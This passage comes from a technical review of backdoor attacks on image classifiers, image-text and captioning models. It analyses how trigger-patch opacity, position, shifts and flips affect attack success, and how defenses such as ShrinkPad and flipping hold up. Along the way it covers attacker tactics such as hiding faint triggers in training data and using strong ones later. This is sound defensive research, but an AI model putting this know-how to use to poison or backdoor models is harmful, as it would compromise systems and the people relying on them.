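In every row, a stronger test pattern worked better. With 577 poisoned pictures and a training opacity of 0.2, the success rate was 7% when the test pattern was weaker than the training pattern, 75% when the two matched and almost 100% when the test pattern was stronger. The cartoon worked even at a training opacity of 0.02, which changes a pixel value by at most about 5. With 115 poisoned pictures and a test opacity of 0.2, its success rate was 83%.

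A linear classifier shows why the effect goes in one direction. Suppose it assigns the target class when its total is positive, its total for a clean picture is −5, and its total for the pattern on its own is K. A blend of the two with opacity α then has the total

(1 − α)·(−5) + α·K

If training requires a total of at least 1 on poisoned pictures whose pattern has an opacity of 0.2, then K must be at least 25. With K = 25, the total rises with opacity, from −2 at 0.1 to 1 at 0.2 and 10 at 0.5, so a pattern that is too faint leaves the total below zero.

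The same formula explains why models trained on fainter patterns often did better on faint test patterns. If the training opacity is 0.1, K must be at least 55 to reach the same total, so the classifier must respond more than twice as strongly to the pattern. It then assigns the target class even at an opacity of 0.1. But a stronger response is harder to learn, especially from few examples. This fits the results with 115 poisoned pictures, where the model trained at an opacity of 0.1 did worse on the strong test patterns than the one trained at 0.2.

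Real networks aren't linear, so a stronger patch isn't guaranteed to work, but it also helped in the clean-label attack. Turner and colleagues trained models on images with amplitude-16 patches in all four corners, then tested them with both the faint patch and the full-strength one. Whenever the faint patch succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength patch succeeded almost every time. An attacker can therefore hide the patch from people who inspect the training data and still use an obvious one later, as Chen and colleagues did with glasses that were faint in the training pictures. A researcher who tests only the faint patch could greatly underestimate the backdoor's success rate.

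The stronger patch must still have the same pattern. When Chen and colleagues tested glasses other than the ones in the poisoned pictures, the success rate was 0%. Stronger can also mean darker. If the model had learned a patch darker than its surroundings, the formula suggests that an even darker patch would work better and a brighter one worse. The patch's pattern, shape and color can all change in many ways at once, and *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), which describes the same gray-value test, concludes that the exact relationship between appearance and success is hard to describe.

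Changing the colors of the whole image weakens the attack much less. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-34 backdoored with a black and white square, randomly shifting the brightness, contrast, hue or saturation of the patched test images. The attack's success rate stayed at 100% even with the largest shifts. When the square had an opacity of 0.2, the rate never fell below 98.4%. The clean-label attack's rate fell the most, from 98.7% to 92.6% with the largest brightness shifts.

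This is consistent with their finding about darker gray pixels. The largest brightness setting multiplies every pixel value by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4, so a white pixel never falls below 153 and a black one stays at 0. Most of the contrast within the square survives, whereas the test with gray pixels reduced it all the way to zero. Random noise was no better as a defense. At the highest level they tested, accuracy on clean images fell to 36.4%, while the attack with the opaque square still succeeded every time. Li and colleagues therefore recommend defenses that move the patch instead of changing its colors.

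## Where the patch sits during training

If the patch is in the same place in training and at test time, its position matters mainly when the patch is small, and the best position differs between datasets. An attacker can also put the patch in random places, which makes the backdoor harder to learn from very few poisoned images but can make the attack stronger when there are more.

### Corners and middle in the 2023 grid

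Abad and colleagues compared patches in the four corners with patches in the middle of the image.

| Dataset | Patch width | Success in the corners | Success in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 4% or 6% | about equal in all four | lower, around 10% for most black and white patches |
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 8% | about the same as in the middle | about the same as in the corners |
| TinyImageNet | 4% to 8% | mostly near 0%, at most 40% | much higher |

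The rates around 10% and near 0% probably both mean that the attack failed completely, because a model without a backdoor may score about 10% with ten classes and close to 0% with 200.

Abad and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on where the objects are. They argue that objects are usually in the middle of the image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not in TinyImageNet. This explanation works well for MNIST, where a patch in the middle covers part of the digit.

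This explanation doesn't fit the TinyImageNet results. If objects could be anywhere, a patch in the corner would overlap them about as often as one in the middle, and all positions should work about equally well, but the middle worked far better. The premise is also doubtful, because TinyImageNet consists of ordinary photographs, and people tend to photograph their subject in the center, as Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) point out in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. TinyImageNet includes boxes marking the objects in its training images, so researchers could test the explanation by comparing images with central and off-center objects.

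AlexNet is another exception. On CIFAR-10, attacks on it reached high success rates only with the patch in the middle of the image, where the object should interfere with the patch most.

Cropping might explain why patches in TinyImageNet's corners failed. A common procedure for these networks resizes an image to 256×256 pixels and keeps only the central 224×224, which removes 16 pixels from each side. Corner patches with side fractions of 4% and 6% would be about 10 and 15 pixels wide, so they would disappear entirely. A patch with a side fraction of 8% would be about 20 pixels wide, so a 4×4-pixel piece would remain. This would fit the finding that only the largest corner patches ever had much success. This is only a guess, because Abad and colleagues mention resizing but not cropping, and the cropping would have to apply to TinyImageNet alone.

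Two papers from 2026 favor central patches, although neither tests ordinary image classification. *BadBone* (2026) attacks pretrained networks that users adapt by learning a pattern to add to their images. When the attacker wanted the model to predict a chosen class, a 10-pixel patch worked better in the center than in the bottom right corner, where it succeeded 80.6% of the time. When the attacker only wanted the model to make mistakes, the two positions worked almost equally well.

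*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) measures how a patch's position relative to the object affects attacks on segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. When the attack relabeled an object as background, the success rate was 94% with the patch at the object's center, 89% elsewhere on the object and 70% outside it. When the attack relabeled the object as a different object, the rate fell only from 94% to 90%. Overlap with the object therefore doesn't always weaken a patch. But an attack on segmentation has to change the labels of the object's own pixels, so a patch on the object has an advantage it might not have in classification.

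### Objects worn on the face

Face recognition allows a cleaner test of position because researchers can move an object without changing its size. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and clip-on earrings. They labeled photographs showing the chosen object as the target person and retrained the last two layers of networks already trained to recognize faces.

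When poisoned photographs made up 25% of the training set, six of the objects had success rates of 98% to 100% on VGG-16. The earrings reached only 69% and lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 92%. Their small size probably isn't the reason, since two temporary tattoos of similar size succeeded 99% of the time.

Wenger and colleagues then tested position directly by editing images to move the earrings to the middle of the face and the sunglasses and bandana to the neck. They trained new models for each placement.

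| Network | Object | Success, on face | Success, off face | Clean accuracy, on face | Clean accuracy, off face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Earrings | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| VGG-16 | Bandana | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| VGG-16 | Sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | Earrings | 98% | 58% | 85% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | Bandana | 99% | 88% | 100% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | Sunglasses | 100% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
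| DenseNet | Earrings | 100% | 86% | 93% | 63% |
| DenseNet | Bandana | 98% | 95% | 94% | 64% |
| DenseNet | Sunglasses | 95% | 100% | 98% | 82% |

Moving the same object off the face lowered the success rate in eight of the nine cases. In another test, the success rate of earrings fell as they moved farther from the center of the face.

With the sunglasses at the neck, the attack on DenseNet had a 100% success rate, so Wenger and colleagues' conclusion that triggers fail when they are not on the face is too strong for this model. DenseNet also misclassified 18% of clean photographs, but even if it labeled all of those as the target person, they would be only about 20% of the other nine people's photographs. The sunglasses must therefore account for most of the attack's success. The large loss of clean accuracy would make the attack easy to notice.

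Both problems probably occur because the networks rely mainly on faces. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the model's decisions showed that it still relied on facial features when the person wore earrings. Wenger and colleagues suggest that a model that can't use the object instead learns to associate facial features in the poisoned photographs with the target person, and then misclassifies clean photographs that show those features. Data augmentation may also have contributed, because it shifted the training images by up to 10% and could have pushed objects near the edge partly out of view.

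The middle worked best on TinyImageNet, possibly because the frozen layers similarly give more weight to central features. But the CIFAR-10 experiments in the grid used the same pretrained networks, and small patches usually did worse in the middle there.

The dataset in the face experiments was tiny, so even a very high poison rate meant relatively few poisoned photographs. With about 428 clean training photographs, a rate of 25% corresponds to roughly 143 poisoned ones, which is not far above the number that often sufficed for Chen and colleagues in a much larger dataset.

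Another weakness of worn objects is that similar objects can activate the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues tested models backdoored with a bandana on 26 other accessories, and more than half activated the backdoor over 50% of the time. For models backdoored with sunglasses, only one of 15 other pairs ever did so. But when the researchers removed the three volunteers who wore eyeglasses from the training data, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. The model had apparently learned to tell pairs apart by training on the clean photographs of people in glasses.

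This overlap with ordinary objects may also help a defender find the trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) introduces a method that listed the correct object, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, among its top five guesses 74% of the time. A simple brute-force search did so 56% of the time.

### How a convolutional network detects position

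Position matters even to a convolutional network, which may seem odd because the network applies the same filters everywhere. If the patch moves, the filters' responses should move with it. Many networks then average each filter's responses over the whole image (global average pooling), which should remove any remaining information about position. *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling* (2022) argues that a trigger could therefore activate the backdoor from any position in such a network.

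AlexNet and VGG instead have dense layers after the filters, which can treat each position differently. Suppose the filters produce a 7×7 grid of responses and the patch adds 10 to one cell. The grid's average rises by 10/49, or about 0.2, whichever cell that is. A dense layer has a separate weight for each of the 49 cells. If the patch is always in one corner, only the weights for that corner have to change during training. If its position is random, each cell contains the patch in only about one in 49 poisoned images.

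ResNet and GoogLeNet average features across positions, but they can still detect position because of zero padding. Applying a filter at the edge of an image requires values for pixels outside the image, which the network usually sets to zero. The filter's center only lands on real pixels, so parts of the filter never pass over the pixels near some edges.

For example, a filter could give each position in a row of five pixels the value of the pixel to its right. If only the fifth pixel is white, the filter responds at the fourth position. If only the first pixel is white, the response would fall just outside the left edge of the image, so the network never computes it. With white equal to 1, the average response is 1/5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so averaging doesn't remove the difference. Ten layers of such filters would lose a white pixel anywhere in the first ten columns.

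Kayhan and van Gemert tested how far from the border this effect reaches. They placed small photographs in the top left or bottom right of a black square, added a black border around the square, and trained networks to tell the two positions apart. A ResNet-18 could still tell them apart with a border 128 pixels wide. No pixel in a 224×224 image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so zero padding can reveal position throughout an image of that size. Networks with frozen layers could also distinguish the positions, and layers pretrained on ImageNet worked farther from the border than random ones.

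Position is also easy to extract from networks trained for other purposes. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze a pretrained VGG-16 and ResNet-152, the same ResNet design as in the 2023 grid. They trained one small layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the network's features. On photographs, predicted and true positions correlated at 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the layer received only the image. On an all-black image, which contains no clue to position, ResNet-152 reached 0.99.

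A network may rely on position even when the task doesn't require it. Kayhan and van Gemert trained small networks to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, the blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when it was on the right. A network with zero padding classified 99.8% of test images correctly when they followed the same pattern, but 8.4% when top and bottom were swapped. It had mostly learned the height of the blocks instead of their order. With wider padding, which let every part of the filter pass over every pixel, accuracy was 89.7% in both tests. A static trigger creates a similar shortcut, because the patch's position predicts the target class as reliably as its appearance does.

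Removing the padding doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network without padding can't encode position, yet the unpadded network in the red and green test relied on position completely, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 0.2%. Both results can be correct. Without padding, a blank image produces the same response everywhere, so the response contains no information about position. But the filters still pass over pixels near the edge less often than over others, so a pattern there can produce a different response than it would in the middle.

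Abad and colleagues cite Kayhan and van Gemert and take the differences between positions in their grid as a sign that networks use absolute position. The grid is weak evidence for this because patches in the corner and in the middle also have different surroundings, which could produce the same differences in a network that ignored position. Moving the patch only at test time is a more direct test.

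### One place or random places

Carlini and Terzis compared a patch in the upper left corner with patches in random places. They trained 80 image-text models, eight for each combination of placement and poison count, with 75 to 1,500 poisoned pictures among 3 million.

They again measured the attack's strength with the backdoor z-score, the number of standard deviations by which patched pictures are more similar to one another than clean ones are. The printed formula divides by the variance, but the reported scores fit only if the divisor is the standard deviation. In their example, a difference of 0.68 in similarity was about five standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.14. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, but the scores they report for trained models are all below 6.

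With 75 poisoned pictures, the fixed patch had a z-score of 2.5 when tested in the same corner, and the randomly placed patch scored almost zero. Carlini and Terzis had expected this because a patch that is always in one place should be easier to learn. CLIP's version of ResNet-50 makes it easier still, because it replaces the final averaging with an attention layer that has learned values for each position.

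Adding more poisoned pictures helped the fixed patch only slightly but made the random one much stronger. The two methods worked about equally well at 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01% of the dataset. The fixed patch worked better with fewer, and the random one worked better with more.

Carlini and Terzis describe the improvement from random placement as "orders of magnitude", but the ratio is that large mostly because the starting score is near zero. Similarity can't exceed 1, and clean pictures in their example had an average similarity of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the z-score can't exceed (1 − 0.1)/0.14, or about 6.4. They don't explain why random placement eventually works better. One possible reason is that the patch appears against more varied surroundings, so the model has to learn to recognize the patch itself.

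The crossover at 300 pictures applies to one patch, one dataset and one kind of model, so it may be quite different for an ordinary classifier. A smaller patch would probably raise the crossover, since the *TrojanZoo* attack that had to work in any position depended unusually strongly on patch size.

Other work on random placement doesn't help locate the crossover. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) draws both the patch and its location at random from fixed sets, but Abad and colleagues list its poison rates as 10% to 50%. Those rates are far too high to show how random placement works when few images are poisoned.

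### Position and size in image captioning

Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, tested every combination of six placements and four patch sizes. The models write captions for images instead of choosing a class, and the attack succeeds if the caption contains a phrase the attacker chose. The table gives the success rates.

| Position | 15×15 pixels | 20×20 pixels | 25×25 pixels | 30×30 pixels |
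|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Upper right | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Bottom left | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Bottom right | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Center | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Random | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Position made little difference. With the smallest patch, random placement had the lowest rate, but only by about one percentage point, and the gap disappeared as the patch grew.

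These conditions strongly favor the attacker, who trains the model with a specially designed loss on 3,000 clean images and 3,000 patched ones, so half of the training data is poisoned. The task is also easier than classification in one respect, because a captioning model can describe the object correctly and still add the attacker's phrase. A classifier can give only one answer, so the patch has to outweigh the object. In captioning, it should therefore matter less whether the patch is near the object or covers part of it.

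Smaller patches might still have revealed an effect of position. In a related attack by Lyu with a poison rate of 10%, a patch in the upper left corner succeeded 66% of the time at 5 pixels, 83% at 10 pixels and 98% at 20 pixels. Lyu compared positions using only the 20-pixel patch. In captioning, the success rate was at least 97.9% in every position. In answering questions about images, it was 94.5% with random placement and 97.6% to 99.2% with fixed positions.

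## What happens when the patch is shifted or flipped at test time

A backdoor trained with a static trigger can stop working when the patch moves by only two or three pixels. Li and colleagues measured this in 2020 and used it to design a simple defense that flips or shrinks every image before the model classifies it. Later tests confirm that the defense works against small patches, but it often fails against larger ones and can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images.

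### Moving only the patch

Li and colleagues separate a patch's location from its appearance by drawing the smallest box that contains every pixel with an opacity above zero. The location is the position of the box's bottom right pixel, and the appearance is the color and arrangement of the pixels inside the box. If we count columns from the left and rows from the top, a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner of a 32×32 image has the location (32, 32). Moving it two pixels left changes the location to (30, 32) but not the appearance.

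They used the same setup as in their test of gray values: a VGG-19 and a ResNet-34, CIFAR-10, a black and gray 3×3 square and a poison rate of 25%. They randomly cropped the images before stamping the square on them, so it was always in exactly the same place, the bottom right corner. At test time, they moved the unchanged square around the image and mapped the attack's success rate at each position.

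The attack always succeeded when the patch was in its original corner, but the success rate fell below 50% when the patch was two or three pixels away. Li and colleagues point out that this distance is less than 10% of the image's width. It is also most of the patch's width, which may be the more useful comparison. A 3×3 patch that moves two pixels left and two pixels up covers only one of the nine pixels it covered before, while a 6×6 patch that moves the same distance still covers 16 of its original 36, or 44%.

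The drop may occur because convolutional networks can detect absolute position, or because the edge of the image had become part of the pattern. When a 3×3 filter is centered on the corner pixel, it covers four pixels of the patch and five positions of zero padding. If the patch moves one pixel inward, those five positions contain parts of the photograph instead. Training with the patch away from the edges would help separate the two explanations.

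A larger trigger in a larger image was less sensitive. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested a face recognition network with 2,622 identities, which other researchers had backdoored with a square trigger designed for that network. They altered only the trigger, not the face. With the trigger unchanged, the attack succeeded about 89% of the time. Moving the trigger far enough made the attack fail, but no change too small to see cut the success rate below 50%. Shrinking the trigger lowered the success rate much more than enlarging it.

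The success rate didn't always fall steadily as the trigger moved. It rose when the trigger moved toward the center of the image, and it had small peaks at shifts near multiples of 8 pixels. Pasquini and Böhme suggest the peaks could come from JPEG compression, which divides images into 8×8 blocks. Another possible cause is that networks of this type repeatedly halve the resolution of their features. After three halvings, a shift of 8 pixels moves the features by exactly one cell.

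They repeated the test on a network that estimates age, where the attack's success rate never fell below 40%, even when they completely covered the trigger. That network was already inaccurate before poisoning, and afterward almost all the images it misclassified were assigned to the target class. Ordinary mistakes can therefore account for much of the success rate that remained after the trigger was moved.

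### Flipping or shrinking the whole image

A user who wants to disable a backdoor doesn't know where the patch is, so Li and colleagues suggest transforming the whole image before classifying it. They tested two transformations.

A left-right flip moves a patch from the bottom right corner to the bottom left and mirrors its pattern. ShrinkPad shrinks the image by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. Shrinking a 32×32 image by 4 pixels makes it 28×28, and the black border takes up 240 of the 1,024 pixels. *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox for backdoor research, also uses 4 pixels in its example for 32×32 images.

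For these tests, Li and colleagues replaced the gray pixels in the patch with white ones and used "deer" as the target class. They also attacked the same networks with a fainter version of the patch, at an opacity of 0.2 and a poison rate of 20%. The clean accuracy in the table is for the models trained with the opaque patch.

| Network | Change at test time | Clean accuracy | Success, opaque patch | Success, faint patch |
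|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | None | 91.9% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | Flip | 91.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| VGG-19 | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | not reported | 22.7% | 40.8% |
| VGG-19 | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels | 87.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-34 | None | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | Flip | 93.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-34 | ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | not reported | 14.9% | 18.2% |
| ResNet-34 | ShrinkPad, 4 pixels | 91.4% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

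Flipping reduced clean accuracy by 0.9 points on VGG-19 and 0.5 points on ResNet-34, while ShrinkPad with 4 pixels reduced it by 4.3 and 2.7 points. Flipping has little effect on clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 because a mirrored truck or deer still looks like a truck or deer. It would be a poor choice for traffic signs, where a mirrored "turn left" sign looks like "turn right". It also fails as a defense if the trigger is symmetrical, as in the clean-label attack that Li and colleagues tested.

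Ordinary mistakes can account for nearly all of the attack success that remained after a flip. With flipped images, VGG-19 misclassified 9.0% of clean images. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the model would label about 9.0/9 = 1.0% of the images from other classes as "deer" even without a backdoor. The measured success rate was 1.1%. For ResNet-34, the same calculation gives 0.7%, and the measured rate was 0.8%.

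Neither transformation requires training, clean data or access to the model's weights. Neural Cleanse, a defense that reconstructs the trigger and then removes the backdoor, took about 30,000 seconds (more than eight hours) on VGG-19. It reduced the success rate to 0.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.3%, lower than with either transformation.

The transformations also worked fairly well against a pattern that covers the whole image and is designed to cause as many errors as possible in a clean model. ShrinkPad with 4 pixels reduced that attack's success rate from 100% to 12.4% on VGG-19 and 6.2% on ResNet-34. The VGG-19 rate is well above what ordinary mistakes would produce, so the shift didn't fully disable the trigger on that model.

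### How often the patch returns to its old corner

Because ShrinkPad chooses the position at random, it sometimes puts the patch back where it started. If the image shrinks by k pixels, it can move right by 0 to k pixels and down by 0 to k pixels, which gives (k + 1)² possible positions. Only one of them puts the image in the bottom right corner of the background, with the patch back in its old corner. If every position is equally likely, the patch returns with a probability of

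1/(k + 1)²

The chance is 1 in 9 for a shrinking size of 2 and 1 in 25 for a shrinking size of 4. If the model also tolerates a shift of one pixel in each direction, four positions work instead of one.

| Shrinking size | Patch exactly in its old corner | Patch within one pixel of it | Measured, VGG-19 | Measured, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.7% | 14.9% |
| 4 pixels | 4.0% | 16.0% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

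With a shrinking size of 2, both measured rates are between the two predictions. VGG-19's rate of 22.7% matches success at about two of the nine positions, so the model probably tolerated some one-pixel shifts. ResNet-34's rate was only slightly above the one predicted for an exact return, which suggests that it tolerated very little shifting. The faint patch on VGG-19 reached 40.8%, close to the prediction for full tolerance of one-pixel shifts.

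With a shrinking size of 4, both success rates are lower than predicted even if the attack works only when the patch returns exactly to its corner. Chance can't explain this, since the patch should return there in about 360 of the 9,000 test images from other classes. Ordinary misclassifications alone would give a success rate of about 1.4% on VGG-19, so the patch must have failed nearly every time it returned.

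Blurring is a likely reason. ShrinkPad shrinks the patch along with the rest of the image, so even in its old corner the patch doesn't look the same as before. When a 32-pixel image shrinks to 28 pixels, a 3-pixel patch becomes 3 × 28/32 = 2.6 pixels wide. The software calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of its nearest old neighbors (bilinear interpolation). With the usual alignment of pixels, this has the following effects on the three columns of the patch:

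| Column of the patch | Shrinking size 2 | Shrinking size 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Outer, at the image's edge | 97% outer, 3% middle | 93% outer, 7% middle |
| Middle | 90% middle, 10% inner | 79% middle, 21% inner |
| Inner, next to the photograph | 83% inner, 17% photograph | 64% inner, 36% photograph |

The rows of the patch mix in the same way. If a white pixel in the middle column has a black neighbor in the inner column, column mixing alone darkens it from 255 to about 230 with a shrinking size of 2, and to about 200 with a size of 4. Darkening the patch's brighter pixels also weakened the backdoor when the patch stayed in place. The patch's inner corner pixel changes even more, because the photograph mixes in from two sides. With a shrinking size of 4, only 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of it still comes from the patch.

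Blurring would also explain why the success rate fell so steeply between the two shrinking sizes. If two of the 25 positions had still worked with a shrinking size of 4, the success rate would have been 8%, five times the measured rate. This calculation assumes that each image gets its own random position. Li and colleagues describe the padding as random but don't say whether they drew a new position for each image. If many images shared one position, the rates would depend heavily on which positions they drew.

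ShrinkPad therefore changes the patch's appearance as well as its location, so moving only the patch is the better test of position.

### How the model treats a moved patch

Li and colleagues used two methods to examine what changes inside the model. One was a saliency map, which shows how strongly the score for the predicted class responds to a small change in each pixel. On ordinary patched images, the most influential pixels were mainly in the patch, and the outline of the object had little influence. After ShrinkPad with 4 pixels, the most influential pixels were mainly on the object, as we would expect if the model were ignoring the patch.

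The second method compares the parts of the network that matter most for each image. It multiplies the output of every channel (the responses of one filter) by an adjustable gate, which can be zero or positive. It then searches for the gates that minimize

difference between the gated and the original prediction + γ·(sum of all gates)

The constant γ sets how strongly the method favors small gates. A channel keeps a large gate only if the model's prediction on that image depends on that channel. The channels with large gates form the image's critical routing path.

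They chose 100 test images from classes other than "deer" and made two more versions of each, one with the patch and one with the patch followed by ShrinkPad. In each layer, they measured how strongly the gates for the three versions correlated. The gates for clean images and for patched images after ShrinkPad were highly correlated. The gates for patched images without ShrinkPad were much less similar to either.

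This shows that the model processes an image with a moved patch much like a clean image, but it isn't independent evidence of why the backdoor fails. The method chooses gates that preserve the prediction, and the model usually gives the clean and shifted versions the same correct label, while it labels the ordinary patched version "deer". We would therefore expect the clean and shifted versions to have similar gates whatever made the backdoor fail. The saliency maps also cover only a few examples.

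Accuracy on patched images is a more direct test. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) applied ShrinkPad to ResNet-34 models backdoored with small patches. The patch then made almost no difference to accuracy, although accuracy was much lower than before. The models correctly classified 57.99% of clean images and 57.85% of patched ones on CIFAR-10, 41.84% and 41.78% on GTSRB (German traffic signs), and 71.79% and 71.61% on Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes).

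### Other datasets and larger patches

The 2020 experiment covers one dataset of tiny images, one small patch in one corner and two convolutional networks. Its poison rate of 25% is far higher than an attacker needs. Training on thousands of patches in exactly the same place may have taught the models the position more precisely than 50 examples would.

Later tests of ShrinkPad used lower poison rates and other images. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, poisoned 5% of the training set and shrank the images by 10%. Yu and colleagues also poisoned 5%. Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, used a larger 6×6-pixel patch. The table shows the rates before and after ShrinkPad.

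| Experiment | Dataset | Patch, in pixels | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2×2 | 100% → 10.3% | 94.9% → 90.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Part of ImageNet | 32×32 | 90.5% → 45.6% | 80.2% → 66.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2×2 | 100% → 2.9% | 88.4% → 58.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | GTSRB | 2×2 | 100% → 3.3% | 98.3% → 41.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | Imagenette | 9×9 | 97.1% → 1.1% | 84.6% → 71.8% |
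| Miah and Bi | CIFAR-10 | 6×6 | 100% → 49.5% | 95.0% → 69.9% |
| Miah and Bi | GTSRB | 6×6 | 93.7% → 16.2% | 94.7% → 9.1% |

The 2×2 patches mostly stopped working, so the effect doesn't depend on a poison rate of 25%. The CIFAR-10 result from Huang and colleagues also fits the geometry. Ten percent of 32 pixels is 3.2, and if they rounded this to 3, the patch would return to its old corner in 1 of 16 cases, or 6.3%. The measured success rate of 10.3% is a little higher, and ordinary mistakes and some tolerance of small shifts may have made up the difference.

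The 6×6 patch on CIFAR-10 and the 32×32 patch on ImageNet kept about half of their success, possibly because they were large relative to the shift. If the ImageNet pictures were 224 pixels wide, shrinking them by 10% would move the patch by at most about 22 pixels in each direction, so it would always overlap its original position. On CIFAR-10, a 3-pixel shift moves a 2×2 patch completely off its original position. On Imagenette, where images are 256 pixels wide, a 10% shift would move the 9×9 patch by up to almost three times its width. These experiments also used different networks and may have differed in how much the images were shrunk, so they don't isolate the effect of patch size.

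Clean accuracy fell much further in most of these tests than in the 2020 experiment. The earlier models had trained on randomly cropped images with 4 pixels of padding, so their training data already included slightly off-center objects and borders. In one comparison by Yu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model from an attack that includes random transformations in training lost 3.1 points, while the ordinary backdoored model lost 30.4. Training on transformed images can't be the whole explanation, because the same attack's model on GTSRB still lost 54 points.

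A low attack success rate after ShrinkPad doesn't always mean that the defense was useful. In the GTSRB test by Miah and Bi, the attack failed more often after ShrinkPad, but the model also classified only 9.1% of clean images correctly. This problem shows up directly in robust accuracy, the share of patched images that get their true label. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) applied ShrinkPad to 18-layer residual networks trained with a poison rate of 10%. Robust accuracy rose from 5.3% to 67.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 3.7% to 27.1% on GTSRB, where the model classified 96.1% of clean images correctly without the defense.

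Photographing a patched image can also shift and resize the patch. Li and colleagues printed some patched CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The model trained with the static trigger correctly classified every photo shown in the paper, so the trigger failed in those cases. Pasquini and Böhme had eight volunteers hold a printed trigger next to their faces in front of a webcam. At each tested position, size and angle, it worked about as often as a digital trigger, although the network was usually less confident. The CIFAR-10 photos are too few to estimate a success rate, but the webcam test shows that a backdoor can work through a camera when its trigger still works after small shifts.

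## When a backdoor survives shifts and flips

A backdoor can survive a shift or a flip if the patch appeared in several places in the training images, or if the pattern looks the same after the change. The type of network may matter too. In the 2020 experiment, a shift of two or three pixels disabled the backdoor, but those convolutional networks were trained with the patch in only one corner.

### Stamping before or after augmentation

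Most people who train image classifiers use data augmentation, which makes small random changes to an image each time the image comes up in training. Li and colleagues randomly cropped each image before stamping the patch on it, so the patch stayed in one corner.

An attacker has to control the training program to stamp the patch onto images after cropping. Someone who only contributes images to a dataset must stamp them first, so the victim's crops move the patch along with the rest of the picture.

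Suppose a 32×32 picture of a truck has the false label "deer" and a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner. The crop adds a 4-pixel black border on every side, which makes the image 40×40, and then cuts out a random 32×32 window. The window can be in any of nine horizontal and nine vertical positions, or 81 in total. If the attacker stamps the patch after the crop, it is in the corner in all 81 cases.

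A patch stamped before the crop covers rows and columns 34 to 36 of the bordered image. The table shows how the crop then affects the patch. The last column gives the expected number of times each outcome occurs in 300 passes over the data, which is how long Li and colleagues trained their ResNet-34.

| Patch after the crop | Example of a window | Windows, out of 81 | Times in 300 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
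| Whole, in its old corner | columns 5–36, rows 5–36 | 1 | about 4 |
| Whole, but up to 4 pixels away in each direction | columns 7–38, rows 6–37 | 24 | about 89 |
| Partly cut off | columns 4–35, rows 5–36 | 24 | about 89 |
| Gone | columns 2–33, rows 5–36 | 32 | about 119 |

In about 40% of passes, the model gets a truck labeled "deer" with no patch. This is an ordinary labeling mistake, from which the model learns nothing about the patch. An attacker with 50 poisoned images would get only about 15 whole patches into each pass.

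The surviving patches, however, appear in 25 different places, the same ones ShrinkPad can move the patch to when it shrinks an image by 4 pixels. A model that has learned the patch in all of these places should be much harder to defend with a small shift. Random left-right flips would add 25 mirrored versions near the bottom left corner.

A larger patch loses less. With the same crop, at least one pixel of a 5×5 patch remains in every window.

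### How ordinary augmentation affects a fixed patch

In clean-label attacks, augmentation can nearly disable a fixed patch. Turner and colleagues compared a patch in one corner with copies in all four corners, using "frog" as the target class. Without augmentation, the two worked about equally well. With random left-right flips and 2-pixel crops, the single patch became almost useless, while the four-corner pattern worked better than before.

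If a 2-pixel crop means a 2-pixel border, the crop never removes an entire 3×3 patch, so missing patches can't be the whole reason. But the patch stays whole in only 9 of the 25 possible windows, and it appears in its original position and orientation, as it does at test time, in only 1 of 50 cases. The four-corner pattern keeps at least one copy whole in every window. Turner and colleagues suggest that augmentation strengthened that attack because it made the images harder to classify, which made the model rely on the patch.

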